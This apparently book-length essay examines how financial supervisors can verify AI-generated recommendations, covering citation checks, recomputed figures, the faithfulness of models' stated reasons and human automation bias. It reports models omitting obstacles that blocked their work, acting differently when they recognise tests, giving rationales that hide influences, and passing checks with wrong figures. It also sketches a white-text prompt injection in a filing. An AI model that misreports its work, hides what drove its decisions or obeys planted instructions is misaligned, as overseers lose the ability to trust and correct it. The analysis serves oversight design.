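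*CiteVQA* (2026), a test of whether models can point to the right place in a document, reports precision and recall separately and also combines them into a single F1 score. An authority should be wary of the combined score, because a bundle with 100% precision and 50% recall gets the same F1 (67%) as one with those figures reversed, although the first omits half the evidence and the second only wastes the reviewer's time. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on US company filings, has a more useful marking scheme that separates omissions from errors by labelling each key point of an answer as present, partial, missing or incorrect.

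*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) provides the measurement closest to a supervisor's needs for financial documents. It tested ten small open models, which an authority that can't send confidential returns to an outside company could run on its own hardware. The 1,000 questions were about figures from 90 recent filings by 45 large US companies. For each question, a model received three pages and had to return the number, its unit, the page and a word-for-word quote containing the number, or say that the figure wasn't there. A program then checked whether the quote was on the page and contained the number.

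The best result was 84.5% of answerable questions answered correctly with a valid quote. Depending on the model and setup, between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000 were wrong but still passed every check. In the most accurate setup, 36 wrong answers passed alongside about 739 right ones, so nearly 5% of the answers with a valid quote were wrong. In the setup with 167 wrong answers, that share was 24%.

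In one case the question was about Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months. The model quoted the correct line, which holds four figures, but took −2,874 from the wrong column instead of 3,145. When the models answered once and without extended reasoning, 30% of the undetected errors used the wrong period or column from the right line, and another 57% had the wrong scale or unit. Nandula suggests making models quote the column heading and the statement of units as well, which would be a sensible rule for any bundle that contains figures.

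Nandula also told the models which check had failed and let them try again. Accuracy rose by up to 3.9 percentage points, but the number of undetected errors never fell, and for four models it rose significantly. A model can pass the check by finding a line that contains its wrong number. An authority that automatically sends faulty bundles back to the model until they pass may therefore get bundles that pass more often without containing fewer undetected errors. Extended reasoning before the answer worked better. It reduced undetected errors in all five ranked models that offered it, though the drop in one could have been due to chance.

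The strongest current models would probably do better than these small ones. But every answerable question came with the right page, whereas a supervisor's system has to find that page among millions.

### Recomputing the figures

An ordinary program that follows fixed rules can calculate the figures before the language model writes and check them afterwards, so the model doesn't need to do the arithmetic. Such a program is called a deterministic layer because it always gives the same result for the same input.

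Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026), in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, measured how much this helps. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both since overtaken by newer models, what an investor should buy with a small amount of cash. A program checked each answer against fixed rules, including whether the orders cost more than the available cash and whether the answer cited a fact that was not in the scenario. The broker charged $2.50 for each $1,000, or part of $1,000, in an order. The fee was therefore $2.50 for one $900 order but $5.00 for two $450 orders, so splitting the money was a violation.

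In 24 deliberately awkward scenarios with three runs each, GPT-5.5 gave valid answers in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 53%. Explaining the rules in words hardly changed these rates (58% and 57%). When a program did the fee arithmetic and put the results in the prompt, the rates rose to 100% and 99%.

Barbieri and colleagues conclude that computation, not judgement, caused most failures. This fits GPT-5.5, whose violations were all needless splits or orders too small to justify the fee. Opus 4.8 mostly failed by giving no amounts, which happened in 30 of its 72 runs. Supplying the arithmetic fixed this too, so the missing calculation was probably the obstacle, but omitting an amount is different from miscalculating it. The scenarios were also built around fees, which made arithmetic the most likely point of failure.

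One of their simulated advisers, programmed to agree with a reference portfolio but split its orders, matched the reference 94% of the time but broke a rule in 42% of its runs. An experienced supervisor might likewise agree with the order to Bank A even though the order's evidence bundle contains two false claims.

For Bank A, a deterministic layer could recompute the 128%, the 109% and the 31%, and confirm that 31 is more than 25. But it would approve the third claim unless it also had a reliable register of which limits were in force. The fact check in the investment study has the same weakness, because it tests only whether a cited fact is on the scenario's list of permitted facts, not whether the fact supports the advice. No program can calculate whether a dividend suspension is proportionate, or tell from the file alone that an annex is missing if nothing in the file refers to it.

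The layer also relies on the bank's own classifications. Under the EU's liquidity rules, a bank generally assumes that 25% of a company's operational deposits, the money it needs for services such as payments, would leave under stress, and 40% of its other uninsured deposits. If Bank A had wrongly classified €1 billion as operational, its correct outflows would be €5.15 billion rather than the reported €5.00 billion, and its correct ratio would be about 106%. A program that divides the reported totals would still return 109% and miss the error.

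### Obstacles that the model leaves out

The model that did the work is a poor choice to compile the list of missing documents, because it may leave some out. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

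According to the system card highlights discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the two models otherwise did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If models behave better when they recognise a test, the omissions could be more frequent in ordinary use. None of these findings concerned supervisory files, so an authority can't use them to estimate how often its own system would hide a gap. They do show that newer models don't automatically disclose gaps more reliably.

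In Bank A's case, a report of "board minutes reviewed, no discussion found" would mislead the reviewer if the system had tried to open the May annex and failed. Ordinary software can prevent this, whatever the model writes, by copying every failed search and unopened file from the log into the bundle and comparing the papers listed in each board agenda with those on file. If the May agenda lists an annex that the authority doesn't have, the fourth claim should reach the reviewer with a warning.

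### Filings written by AI and read by AI

Even a bundle that links every claim correctly to its source can rely on poor sources. Machado warned that when a bank's AI drafts a filing and the supervisor's AI reads it, the result could be "AI assessing AI while underlying realities" stay hidden.

Suppose Bank A has to explain how it manages its reliance on large depositors. Its model drafts eight fluent pages that cover every point in the ECB's published guidance. The supervisor's model compares the pages with the same guidance and finds every point covered, but neither model has checked the bank's deposit data. This can happen even if the bank doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because a model given the guidance will naturally write text that covers it. A bank could also run its draft through a model similar to the supervisor's first and revise it until nothing was flagged, which would improve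 the text without making the bank safer.

A filing could even contain instructions for the model that reads it, an attack known as prompt injection. The credit product in Guda and colleagues' study reduced this risk by passing only selected fields to the model, but a manipulated value within a field could still get through. An audit can catch such a value if it pushes the decision away from what the policy requires, but not if the result still looks consistent with the policy. A supervised bank would risk a lot by trying this, so polished but empty text is probably the more common problem.

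The ECB's countermeasures start with sampling raw data. For Bank A, the supervisor could pick deposit accounts at random and compare each contract with the bank's classification of the account in its return. If 5% of the accounts are misclassified, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. The supervisor has to choose the accounts, because the bank could pick only correctly classified ones.

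Independent indicators can contradict the bank's account of itself. For example, Bank A might describe its funding as stable while offering far higher interest than its competitors to attract new deposits. Small banks without traded shares or bonds may have few such indicators.

Data might look suspiciously neat if a liquidity ratio ends every quarter at exactly 112%, or if risk reports from three subsidiaries contain the same sentences. Reviewers need experience to spot such patterns, and this is the easiest of the ECB's three checks to defeat, because a model can write untidy prose on request. Machado gave no figures on how often ECB staff carry out any of these checks. Sampling looks the most dependable, but it takes up the time of people who can read a deposit contract.

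The bundle can help by showing what type of source each link leads to. Transaction records, signed contracts and management summaries differ in strength as evidence, and a summary written by the bank's AI is only another claim. Two citations count as one piece of evidence if the bank generated both documents from the same draft. When a claim decides the supervisory measure, the chain of links should end at a record created before anyone had a reason to describe it to the supervisor.

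## Whether the model's stated reasons can be relied on

The system that recommended the order against Bank A also gave a rationale, meaning its stated reasons for the recommendation. The rationale ended, "The board has never discussed the bank's reliance on a few large depositors, so the bank should suspend its dividend until it has." With a good evidence bundle, the reviewer can discover that the board did discuss this reliance. But links to documents cannot show whether the system would have recommended something else if it had found that discussion.

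### Plausible, sound and faithful rationales

A rationale is plausible if it convinces the person who reads it, sound if its claims are true and support the conclusion, and faithful if it names the factors that produced the output. It can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose the system recommended an order because of how the supervisor worded the request, which asked for "a closer look" at the large depositors. A rationale that omits the wording would be unfaithful, even if it were plausible and sound.

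| Rationale | Property | Why it lacks the other two |
|---|---|---|
| "The board ignored a serious risk, so the bank should stop paying dividends." | Plausible | The board did discuss the risk, and its supposed silence had no effect on the output |
| "LCR 1.28 > 1.09; top10 .31; +HQLA restores margin." | Sound | Few reviewers would find this shorthand convincing, and the figures did not tip the system |
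| "The request asked for a closer look, and requests like that usually come before an order." | Faithful | No reviewer would accept it, and it is no reason to restrict a bank |

Language models can easily produce plausible reasons because they have learned from a vast amount of human argument. A reviewer can check whether those reasons are sound by comparing them with the file. It is harder to check whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model actually reached its recommendation, because the evidence for that isn't in the text.

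Many current models also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer with a rationale. The reviewer often sees only the answer and its rationale, which can differ from the chain of thought.

### Testing a rationale by changing the inputs

To test faithfulness, researchers change or remove one input, run the system again, and compare the output and the stated reasons with the originals. It counts against a rationale if the output stays the same after they remove an input the rationale cited, or if the output changes because of an input the rationale never mentioned.

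Suppose an auditor removes the board minutes from Bank A's file and runs the case ten times. The system still recommends the order every time. In seven runs, the rationale still includes the claim that the board never discussed the depositors, although the system no longer has any source for it. The recommendation therefore doesn't seem to depend on the minutes, even though the rationale relies on them.

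The original rationale may be unfaithful, or the fall in liquidity and the board's silence may each be enough for an order by itself. In that case, removing either one would change nothing, even though both were real reasons. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a paper on explanations of refused requests, points out that each factor then scores zero on a test of whether it was necessary.

The auditor therefore has to remove evidence in combinations. With four claims there are up to 2⁴ = 16 versions of the file, so running each version ten times takes up to 160 runs. If the minutes make no difference in any version, they had no influence. If the system still recommends the order when the minutes are the only evidence against the bank, they were probably a real reason.

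Comparing one run with the minutes to one run without them would give only weak evidence of whether the minutes affect the recommendation. If a system recommends an order in 80% of runs, one run with the minutes and one without will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) even if the minutes have no effect. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not account for this variation and treat single runs as conclusive.

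The fourth claim says that something is missing, so the auditor can also supply it and see what happens. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with small open models. Each model chose between several options, such as films, that had short profiles, and then named a fact missing from a rejected option's profile. Rastogi added a sentence stating that fact and asked again. For comparison, Rastogi also tried an unrelated sentence of similar length, and put both sentences in the profile of an option the model had not mentioned.

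The results were mixed. In one set of 387 questions, adding the missing fact changed the model's choice more often than adding the unrelated sentence. When only one of the two changed the choice, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often. Two other sets, with different models or more options, did not reliably show this difference. The unrelated sentence also had more effect in the rejected option's profile than elsewhere, so even an irrelevant edit can change a model's choice. An auditor who adds the May annex to Bank A's file should therefore also try an irrelevant annex of the same length. About 32% of the models' specific complaints about missing facts were false, because the profile already contained the fact.

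Software can routinely test whether a model's decisions and rationales change coherently when the evidence they cite is removed. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) reports such a test on a system that sorts banks' money-laundering alerts. The system scored 0.76, while a version that only retrieved documents scored 0.57. The alerts were synthetic, and the higher-scoring system had checks of this kind built in, so an authority shouldn't expect the same gain on real files.

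Removing documents doesn't catch every kind of unfaithfulness. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguish three kinds and match each with a test:

- The model settles on an answer and then constructs a justification for it. Researchers plant a cue, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
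- The model needs to write something to reach its answer, but the words don't describe the computation. Researchers delete or alter steps and see whether the answer suffers as it should.
- The wording carries hidden information. Researchers reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning, and a drop in performance suggests that the exact words mattered.

### What the experiments have found

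Most tests of a model's stated reasons plant a cue in the prompt and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the early tests. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing example questions in which the correct option always had the same letter. The models started to favour that letter, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and argued in detail for the wrong answers.

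Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* tested newer models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers added a hint such as "the answer is C" and counted how often a model that used the hint acknowledged it. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Newer studies show that a model's reasoning can mention influences that its answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 55.4% of these cases the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the answer did not, and in another 11.8% neither did. A reviewer who saw only the answers would have had no sign of the hint in about two thirds of the cases. An authority that stores only the displayed rationale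 may therefore lose the better evidence. It may have no choice, because some providers don't release the full reasoning. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders, including governments, access to the full reasoning.

A reviewer could also ask the model directly about a possible influence, for instance whether the wording of the request affected its recommendation on Bank A. This is worthwhile because *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found, in over 9,000 cases with 11 models, that models almost never mentioned hints unprompted but acknowledged them when asked. The reviewer should also ask about an influence that was not there, since a yes provides no information if the model answers yes to every such question.

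Faithfulness varies widely between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a range of 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight models, with training method mattering more than model size. It also reports that rewarding only correct answers in training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. An authority therefore can't assume that the most accurate model on its shortlist gives the most faithful reasons.

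Comparable figures for the leading commercial models are scarce. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and that those who publish some use different methods. Anthropic's results show unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggest that its reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could control what appears in its reasoning much better than its predecessors could. A model would probably need this ability to mislead a reader deliberately, though having it doesn't make the reasoning unfaithful.

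Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured something closer to a supervisor's needs. If a rationale is faithful, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models short profiles, for example of patients who might have heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation for each. Other models then had to predict the answer for a slightly different profile, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

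(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the score is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, by about 2 to 4 percentage points. So a model's own explanations contained some information about that model that another model's explanations did not.

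However, 5–15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have overtaken. The tasks were yes-or-no questions about tidy profiles, whereas a bank's file contains many more factors that a model could misreport.

### Informative reasoning and causal explanation

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, replied to the hint studies in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). The hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down, so it had little need to mention them. METR gave models mathematics problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answer, some of which the models could decode only in writing. In 21,272 runs with clues that had to be decoded in writing, METR found three in which the model plausibly neither showed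 its steps nor mentioned the clue.

Under this relaxed standard, a model that decodes the clue step by step but writes that it saw the numbers in a dream still passes. Under the strict standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, models were unreliable even with complicated clues. But METR had a second model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the first model had used one. The second model caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't.

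These rates are impressive, but a detector with them would still raise many false alarms where improper influence is rare. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were affected, it would flag nearly all 50 and about 36 of the others, so roughly four in ten alarms would be false.

It would probably also do worse on supervisory files. The answer to a hard mathematics problem looks suspicious if no derivation leads to it, whereas Bank A's file contains enough material to argue for several measures. The influences that would worry a supervisor most, such as the bank's name or the tone of its letters, are also simple enough to affect a recommendation without the model reasoning about them in writing. Models can do more and more without written reasoning; according to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without it "is greatly expanded".

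Barez and colleagues distinguish a justification, which gives grounds for thinking a conclusion is right, from a causal explanation, which describes what produced it. When asked to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a rough estimate, similar to looking up a table, with a calculation of the sum. But when asked how it had done this, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That description justifies the answer, 95, but is wrong about how the model reached it. Barez and colleagues suspect that such gaps are hard to avoid, because a model does many things in parallel and a text can only describe them one at a time.

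One test treats a statement in a model's reasoning as irrelevant if the model gives the same answer when the statement is replaced with its opposite. This goes too far. A court may reject an appeal because it was both late and unfounded. Reversing either ground alone would not change the result, but both are relevant.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint studies count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. For some models, more than half of the texts labelled unfaithful passed other tests of faithfulness. With more room to reason, models mentioned hints up to 90% of the time in some settings. The criticism of the headline figures is fair, but an omission still matters to a supervisor when the missing factor should not have influenced the recommendation.

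The model's written reasoning is best treated as a lead to investigate. An auditor has found something important if the reasoning on Bank A includes the remark that the request "seems to want an order", but has learned much less if it includes nothing improper.

### The Financial Stability Institute on explaining models

Some systems give no reasons. A model that ranks 1,000 firms for inspection may produce only a score for each, and staff then need another method to find out which factors determined the score. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Financial Stability Institute paper, reviews these "post hoc" methods, which analyse a model after it has produced an output. The paper covers models that banks and insurers use, but the methods work the same way on a supervisor's own models.

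The SHAP method divides the score among the input factors. Suppose a firm scores 20 with no problems, 50 if only its liquidity has fallen, 30 if it only relies on a few depositors, and 80 if both apply. SHAP averages what each factor adds over the possible orders of adding them:

- Liquidity: ((50 − 20) + (80 − 30)) ÷ 2 = 40
- Depositors: ((30 − 20) + (80 − 50)) ÷ 2 = 20

The two figures add up to the 60 points above the starting score. But they don't show that 20 of those points arise only when both problems occur together, which may be what a supervisor wants to know.

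Another method, LIME, slightly alters the inputs many times and fits a simpler model to the results to show which factors matter most near this case. A counterfactual explanation, the easiest kind for a layperson to understand, gives the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the output, such as "with a liquidity ratio of 114%, Bank A would not have been on the list".

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that all such explanations can misrepresent the model's actual decision and still look plausible. Small changes in the data can produce very different explanations, and an explanation that fits one case may not hold for others. There is also no agreed measure of whether an explanation is correct. They recommend using several methods together for complex models. They also note that a language model's reasoning can look human without showing how the model reached its conclusion.

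They would still let firms use some hard-to-explain models if these perform clearly better and the firm adds safeguards such as stability tests, monitoring and human oversight. This is sensible, but human oversight can be circular. If the overseer judges the output mainly by reading the model's own rationale, oversight depends on the explanation whose weakness it is supposed to make up for. A supervisor that applies this policy to its own tools needs reviewers with independent information.

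### Does a supervisor need faithful reasons?

An authority could reply that it never relied on the model's reasons in the first place. Its argument would run like this:

1. When the authority imposes a binding measure, the law requires it to give its own reasons.
2. Those reasons are good if they are true, legally relevant and sufficient for the measure, wherever they came from.
3. A reviewer can check all of this against the file without knowing what happened inside the model.
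4. The authority can adopt the reasons that pass as its own and drop the rest.
5. Therefore the authority doesn't need the model's rationale to be faithful.

Supervisors already treat other sources this way. An authority can act on a tip-off from a competitor with a grudge once inspectors have confirmed it. Barez and colleagues describe a similar view in medicine, that a model's textbook explanation can help a doctor verify a diagnosis even if the model copied the diagnosis from similar cases.

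The argument holds for much of Bank A's case. The 31% is correct however the model reached it, and the reviewer can drop the two false claims without asking whether they influenced the output. People's stated reasons also sometimes differ from their real ones, and supervisors don't have to prove their motives before sending a letter. However, a model's hidden preference may affect every case in the authority, not just the cases one person handles.

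Premise 3 is weakest when the authority has discretion. Bank A's true figures could support several measures, and a model can write a plausible rationale for each. A reviewer who checks the rationale for the proposed measure learns that the measure is defensible, but not why the system chose it over the others. If the choice depended on how a supervisor hurriedly worded the request, the authority did not deliberately exercise its discretion. A reviewer can guard against this by choosing a measure from the verified facts before seeing the system's proposal, or by asking the system to argue for a milder measure and comparing the two.

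A model can treat banks unequally even if each decision has sound reasons. Suppose Bank B has the same figures as Bank A but a better-known name, and gets a polite letter instead of an order. Both files may pass review, because the unfairness shows only when somebody compares them. Mayne and colleagues found this pattern in a moral dilemma about a car that must hit one of two groups, where each of GPT-5.2's answers could pass as reasonable by itself. The model let the car continue into four men, explaining that with equal numbers it should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that the women were in the car's path, it swerved into the men.

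In the same experiments, though, education and occupation made explanations of income predictions misleading, while race, sex and age did not. This suggests that the models had trouble describing complicated reasoning more than that they were hiding prejudice. An authority can test for unequal treatment without relying on rationales, for example by taking 100 files, changing only the bank's name, and running both versions through the system. If the change made the system harsher on 12 banks and milder on 2, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time.

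Prompt injection is a more serious problem for the argument because somebody has planted the influence on purpose. Suppose someone hides a sentence in a filing, in white type on a white page, to tell any AI reader that the deposits are stable and need no follow-up. The system recommends no action and cites a real fall in the bank's funding costs as its reason. The reviewer confirms the figure and closes the case. The planted sentence works like a hint in the experiments, and models often don't mention such hints in their answers.

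A bank's writing can influence a model without being designed to trick it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models trusted sources that sounded methodical, whether or not their numbers were valid. Reasoning before answering did not help any of the four models tested to tell impossible statistics from valid ones. A rationale would cite the bank's "detailed analysis" when its professional tone had persuaded the model. One check is to rerun the case without the bank's prose, keeping only the figures and contracts. If the recommendation changes, a person should read the prose closely to see whether it contained real information or only reassurance.

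People use a model's stated reasons to predict what it will do next. If the rationales keep citing breaches of internal limits, a head of department will expect the system to flag such breaches and may stop looking for them by other means. If the system actually reacts to sudden falls in liquidity, it will miss a bank that breaches its limit slowly. Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that rationales improve such predictions on average but sometimes lead people to make wrong ones with confidence. The authority should test the system on invented banks just above and just below the supposed threshold before anyone relies on it.

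The bank also uses the stated reason to predict what would change the result. If the letter to Bank A cites the bank's large depositors as the reason for the order, the bank may spend a year attracting small depositors, only to learn that its liquidity ratio would have justified the order anyway. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* shows how an explanation can be entirely faithful to the rules and still not tell the recipient how to change the result. When several reasons are each sufficient, the authority has to tell the bank all of them and which ones the bank must fix together.

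## Whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations

Two of the four claims in the recommendation about Bank A are false, and a reviewer with the right documents could discover this in an hour or two. Many experiments have tested whether people in a similar position notice such errors, but almost none were in finance. Most involved doctors, because medicine has many cases with known answers and a long history of randomised trials.

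### Automation bias, vigilance and skill

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A reviewer may act on wrong advice, such as by approving the order to Bank A despite having the May annex at hand. A reviewer may also fail to act because the system raised no alarm, as when an AI-ranked inspection list leaves out a firm that needed a visit. Experiments mostly measure the first kind because researchers can easily plant a wrong answer and count who accepts it.

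Loss of vigilance is a different problem, in which reviewers stop looking carefully because there is so rarely anything to find. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search pictures for tools hidden among other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* similarly warns that bank reviewers who find nothing wrong day after day stop paying attention, however expensive a single missed error might be.

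Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as AI systems improve. Suppose a system's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 40% to 20%. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 8 errors now get through instead of 30, so the authority is still better off. But reviewers now catch only 2 errors instead of 20, and their time might be better spent elsewhere.

Loss of skill takes longer to develop. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the rare, difficult cases, while removing the practice that would have kept them good at those cases. A supervisor who has read only AI summaries of board minutes for two years will probably be worse at noticing that an annex is missing.

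The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after, counting only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it.

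This was an observational study, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. It also measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they corrected its mistakes. But reviewers need some unaided skill to correct mistakes, and these doctors may have lost a fifth of theirs in only three months.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, an agent produces more material than anyone can read, so its overseer approves request after request, gradually stops following the work and loses the knowledge needed to step in. They also argue that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the system on them, it may learn to produce what tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. An authority that fine-tuned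 its system on its reviewers' past approvals would run the same risk.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and ran no experiment for it. Some of their evidence consists of software developers' accounts of how dull it is to supervise coding agents. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine gives its users results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. The feedback loop is plausible, but they do not measure it.

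### The detection rate behind a refusal rate

An authority needs the detection rate to know how many errors get through, because a careful reviewer and one who refuses at random can have the same refusal rate. Suppose a system produces 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. One reviewer catches 40% of the errors and also refuses 5% of the correct recommendations. Another catches no errors but refuses 7.1% of the correct recommendations at random. Both refuse about 67 recommendations, but the first lets 30 errors through and the second lets through all 50.

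| | Reviewer who catches 40% | Reviewer who catches nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations refused, of 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Correct recommendations refused, of 950 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| Refusal rate | 6.75% | 6.75% |
| Errors that pass | 30 | 50 |

A higher refusal rate would not prove that a reviewer is better, because the second reviewer could reach 20% just by refusing more good recommendations. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about correction rates and recommends combining them with qualitative reviews of individual cases.

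The first reviewer helps but still approves some wrong recommendations. The share that are wrong falls from 5% before review to 3.2% of those approved (30 out of 932.5). Seven in ten refusals are mistakes, so a manager who looked only at refusals might conclude that the reviewer was obstructive. The 40% catch rate is an assumption, and the experiments suggest that it is not absurdly low or high.

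### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. These figures don't predict what happens with a real product, because the researchers made up the suggestions and used an unusual pattern of errors, with none at first and then a 30% error rate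 immediately afterwards.

Language models produce the same effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free recommendations, and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

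Those averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on these, the doctors with flawed advice got the diagnosis right in only about 62% of the cases with an error. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Such training may help, but it did not solve the problem.

People can also fail to notice that a system has become less reliable. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, summarises a trial published that November in *npj Digital Medicine*. An AI helped 48 doctors classify heart sounds, and the researchers lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to zero. The doctors' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the system had deteriorated, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. The task tested a single skill, 38% of the participants were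 still in training, and real systems rarely collapse so completely. Still, a supervisor's tool could deteriorate after a software update, and an authority that relies on its reviewers to report this may not find out for a long time.

AI advice may also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports on a study by Valerio Capraro and others in which most of the AI advice was wrong. With the advice, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The share of people who answered "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, and paying for correct answers barely helped. The drop in accuracy is unsurprising when most of the advice is wrong, but the drop in "I don't know" answers is more worrying for a supervisor. A reviewer who is unsure about Bank A should ask the bank, and a screen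 that offers only "accept", "change" and "reject" has no option for that.

Comparable trials with lawyers and auditors are hard to find. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that a lawyer's certificate shows that a review took place, but its effectiveness depends on failure rates nobody has measured. Gies Business (2026) describes two experiments on how willing auditors are to rely on AI-supported advice, not on whether they catch its errors. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, propose two experiments that are closer to this question. They predict that automation will lower auditors' motivation and, with it, the quality of their judgement.

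### When people and AI do better together

Tests with planted errors show reviewers at their worst because they leave out the benefits of correct advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) studied overall performance in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which uses standard deviations so that results on different scales can be compared.

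People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but somewhat worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In one of the pooled studies, for example, the AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people and 69% for the two together. The AI was also 73% accurate at classifying birds, but people reached 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment.

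If that is right, human review adds most where supervisors still know more than the system, for instance about whether a bank's management can be trusted, and least to checks that software does better, such as recomputing a ratio. The experiments predate today's models, which probably now do better than supervisors at many tasks where supervisors used to know more. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors that already suggested such a shift. Doctors with a language model scored 76% and doctors without one scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

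However, average accuracy may not show what happens to the errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on tasks such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan was safe. They combined the raters' answers in groups of three. In one condition, raters saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale.

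Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. But the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when tested alone, and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. A second method, which used Gemini to split each task into smaller ones, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but cut accuracy on Gemini's errors from 36.2% to 21.8%. An authority that tracked only overall accuracy would see little change or a small improvement, even though its reviewers were correcting far fewer errors.

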